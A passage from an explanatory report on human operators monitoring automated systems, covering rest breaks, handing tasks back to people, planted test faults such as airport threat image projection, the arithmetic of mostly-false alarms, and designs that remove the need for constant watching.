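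Grouping objects can reduce the number of things a person has to follow. If several objects move together along a shared path, people may be able to track three or four groups instead of three or four objects, though Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence against this. A display could use one symbol for five drones in formation, as long as any drone that leaves the formation gets its own symbol.

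People can also judge the average direction of a large set of objects without following any of them. An operator could see at a glance that a fleet of 40 drones was drifting north, but could miss one stray drone because it would hardly change the average. People notice a change in the number of objects only when it reaches about 10% to 15% of the total, so two of the 40 could disappear unnoticed. A flicker or a fade makes such a change easier to see.

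Trails showing the paths objects have taken reduce how much people must remember, but too many trails clutter the screen. Moving objects in stages can make a chart easier to follow, but this doesn't work for tracking live aircraft, which move at the same time.

Jiang and colleagues developed their guidelines for charts, not control rooms, and say the guidelines still need testing. The table compares the evidence for the main changes.

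| Change to the display | Limit it addresses | Best evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More space between objects | Crowding | Laboratory tracking | Fewer objects fit on the screen |
| Objects on both sides of the screen | Separate limits for left and right | Laboratory tracking | Helps only while the operator looks at the middle |
| Labels always visible | Forgetting which object is which | Students in simulated air traffic tasks | Clutter |
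| Several objects shown as one | Number of things to follow | Laboratory tracking, with mixed results | May hide one that behaves differently |
| All readings on one screen, with abnormal ones marked | Time spent checking | Military operators in a simulated control room | Software has to recognise what is abnormal |

None of this evidence comes from an operational setting. The last change has the strongest support, because Porat and colleagues' operators went from monitoring five drones to 15 or more as their display improved. The better display helped because operators no longer had to check each drone in turn, which has little to do with tracking.

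### Rest, rotation and other work

Mackworth's participants recovered completely after half an hour away from the clock, but that didn't show whether they needed rest or just a change. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared the two. In the study, 521 students watched for small ovals 25 millimetres from the centre of a screen and ignored the more common ones at 20 millimetres. After three and a half minutes, one group rested for 1.76 minutes while a countdown showed how long was left. Another group carried on, and three groups did other tasks. Everyone then did the oval task for 1.76 minutes.

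The table compares performance just before and just after the break. Sensitivity is measured as *A*′, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Activity during the break | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 milliseconds faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 milliseconds slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 milliseconds slower |
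| Remembering positions | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 milliseconds slower |
| Carrying on | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 milliseconds slower |

Only the students who rested became reliably more sensitive, and only those who carried on became reliably less so. Helton and Russell had predicted the order of the groups from resource theory. On this theory, a break helps most when it spares the abilities the watch uses, so remembering letters should do less harm than remembering positions. On both measures, the five groups finished in one of the two predicted orders, which would happen by chance 1.7% of the time, since there are 120 possible orders. But even without the theory, one would expect rest to come first and carrying on last. That leaves only six possible orders, and one of the two predicted orders would then occur by chance a third of the time. The evidence for rest is therefore much stronger than the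 evidence for any particular kind of other work.

Rotating operators between similar screens would probably help less than rest. In Helton and Russell's other experiment, with 266 students and shorter periods of watching, those who switched to watching for a rare letter lost as much sensitivity as those who continued with the same task, although their responses slowed less.

Each session lasted only about seven minutes, so these results don't show how long an operator should rest after an hour or two. Helton and Russell also point out that breaks don't always help, perhaps because people who don't know when a break will end keep watching for the end.

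Rest breaks require more staff. If operators watch for 30 minutes and then rest for ten, each covers a post for three quarters of the time, so three posts need four people. Each post also has 15 handovers in an eight-hour shift, and each new operator has to find out what has been happening. Longer watches mean fewer handovers but more time for attention to lapse. The students in Thackray's study watched clearly labelled aircraft for an hour and a half before they slowed down, so half-hour watches may be unnecessary on such a display. An operator looking for faint signals may need shorter watches.

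### Handing a task back

Rest does little for operators who have stopped checking a machine because it seems reliable. In 1996, Parasuraman and colleagues tested a different remedy: having people do the machine's job for a while. Participants steered and managed fuel in a simulated flight for three 30-minute sessions while a computer monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been catching too few of the computer's misses took over. For everyone else, the computer kept the job.

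All the groups caught few of the computer's misses during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual monitoring, both groups that had taken over caught significantly more. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put the improvement at about 66%. If people had been catching 30% of the misses, they would then catch about 50%, which is still poor for a safety monitor.

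It isn't clear why the handover helped. Practice may have taught people what a fault looks like, but handing over the engines also reminded them that the engines mattered, and a reminder alone would cost an employer less. The experiment followed people for only about 40 minutes afterwards, so it can't show how often an employer would need to repeat the handover.

O'Hara and Higgins found no other experiment that directly tested whether switching tasks between people and automation helps people deal with failures, and the participants in this one were not professionals. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of such switching and estimated a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations on safety measures, including awareness of the situation and recovery from failures, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.55. Some of the studies compared switching with fully manual work, so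 part of the gain may come from having automation at all.

O'Hara and Higgins warn that switching interrupts whatever the operator is doing, adds to the workload and can leave people unsure whether they or the machine are in charge. Operators generally prefer to decide when to switch, but that gives them one more thing to do when they are busy. Johnson found the smallest and least consistent benefits when poor performance triggered the switch.

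A company can also automate less of the work. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which students managed faults with one of three kinds of computer help. When the help failed, students who had only received guidance on how to find faults coped better than those whose computer had diagnosed the faults for them. But with less automation, people have to do more of the work on the many days when the machine would have done it well.

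### Planted faults

Another way to keep people engaged, used at airports, is to insert targets that the employer knows about. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether this helps people find rare targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 25 of 250 displays contained a T, and nobody told the students whether they were right. For about half of the students, the experimenters mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T, and circled it after the student had answered. This raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Students found significantly more of the original targets with the extra displays, and hardly ever reported a T that wasn't there.

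In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that planted targets made people look first at the letters that resembled them but did not make them inspect more of the display, which may explain the result. An operator whose planted faults all involve stuck gauges may therefore become no better at noticing a gauge that reads slightly wrong.

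Planted targets helped even when nobody told people which displays were tests, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making targets feel more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because without it people never learn that they missed a planted target. For operators, feedback would also correct the false impression that a system is reliable, which builds up when they miss failures without knowing it.

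Airport security uses a system called threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs to pictures of passengers' bags and tells screeners afterwards. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the airport they studied, screeners found 88% of the images.

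That figure may overstate how well screeners would find a real weapon, because some may be learning to spot the fake images. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that about a third contained a visual flaw or showed something unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common with loose items in trays than with bags.

Threat image projection has the best evidence from real use of any remedy here. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted it compared with airports that did not, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Several other remedies for missing rare targets did little in the laboratory. For example, showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough.

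In a control room, a simulated fault used to test the operator takes up their time and may lead them to mistake a real failure for a test. The system has to reveal the test before the operator does anything drastic, such as shutting down a plant.

### Alarms that are usually false

People still need to keep watch when a system has an alarm, because if failures are rare, most of the warnings from even a good alarm are false. Suppose that a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 checks, and that the alarm catches 90% of failures but also sounds in 1% of the checks when nothing is wrong. In a million checks, the alarm will sound for 90 of the 100 failures and for 9,999 of the 999,900 checks without a failure. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about one in 112, will be real.

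In general, if *p* is the proportion of checks with a failure, *H* the proportion of failures the alarm catches and *F* its false alarm rate, the proportion of alarms that are real is

*pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

Catching every failure would raise this only to one in 101, so the false alarm rate matters far more. A designer can lower that rate by making the alarm less sensitive, but the alarm will then miss more failures. The table uses signal detection theory to show this trade-off for an alarm with a constant ability to tell failures from normal running (*d*′ = 3.6).

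| False alarm rate | Failures caught | Alarms that are real | False alarms in a million checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 6.5% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 31% | 100 |

Even when an alarm misses more than half of the failures, about two in three of its alerts are false. Uber faced the same trade-off between false alarms and misses when it programmed a one-second braking delay into its test car.

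Alarms can be useful even when most of them are false. At ten seconds per check, an operator would need 28 hours to check all 10,089 alarms, compared with nearly 2,800 hours to make all one million checks. This suits an inspector who can work through a list, but not a driver whose car gives 111 false alarms for every real one.

People tend to ignore alarms that are often false. In 1995, Bliss and colleagues reported that most people responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be real. An operator who did this with the alarm above would respond to fewer than one of the 90 real alarms, although this extrapolates well beyond the range the experiment tested.

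False alarms do less harm when operators can check the situation for themselves. Wickens and others examined about 500 conflict alerts from US air traffic control centres in 2009, and nearly half were false. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored the real ones or responded to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. An alert that is real half the time is also much easier to take seriously than one that is real once in 112 times.

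Operators may also pay less attention to anything the alarm doesn't cover. In the experiment by Wickens, Dixon and Chang described earlier, no alarm covered the bunkers that student pilots had to find. Pilots with spoken instructions and fault alarms found fewer bunkers than pilots who steered by hand without either aid. The gap was 12 percentage points whether they flew one drone or two. The alarms may not explain the whole difference, because the groups contained different pilots and listening to instructions may have taken attention from the camera picture.

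Operators are partly right to look less when the alarm is silent. In the example above, the alarm stays silent in 989,911 checks, and only ten of those are failures, or about one in 99,000. An operator who was barely willing to look for failures that came once in 10,000 checks has little reason to look for these, even though nobody else will catch them.

### Taking the person off the watch

Some monitoring jobs require more than any of these remedies can deliver. Suppose that a machine fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and that its owner will accept one accident in a million hours. The person watching it would have to catch 99% of the failures. If the person caught 88%, like the screeners with their planted images, there would be an accident about every 83,000 hours. Human monitoring would still prevent most accidents, but not enough to meet the owner's limit.

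O'Hara and Higgins give several reasons for keeping people involved. Some decisions are serious enough that a person should make them, some tasks are too difficult or expensive to automate, and people can deal with events that the designers did not foresee. The evidence on planted faults offers little support for the last reason, since employers can plant only the faults they can imagine. But unforeseen events are still a reason to have a capable person available, who doesn't have to spend the shift watching a screen.

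One way to remove the need for constant watching is to design the machine to put itself into a safe state when it detects trouble and then alert a person, as a delivery drone might by landing. The person then has minutes instead of seconds to respond, and can do other work between alerts. The machine still has to detect the problem, and a backup that uses the same sensors may fail at the same time.

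The other way is to reverse the roles, so that the person does the work and the machine watches for mistakes, as automatic emergency braking does in a car. This keeps the person's skills in practice and leaves the dull part of the job to the machine, which doesn't get bored. But the company loses the savings it wanted from automation, and those savings may be why it chose a human monitor.

Removing the person without making either change would usually cause more accidents, because someone who catches half of the failures still prevents half of the accidents. An airliner can't stop in mid-air and wait for help, so its pilots have to stay ready to take over. That is a good reason to let them fly by hand some of the time.
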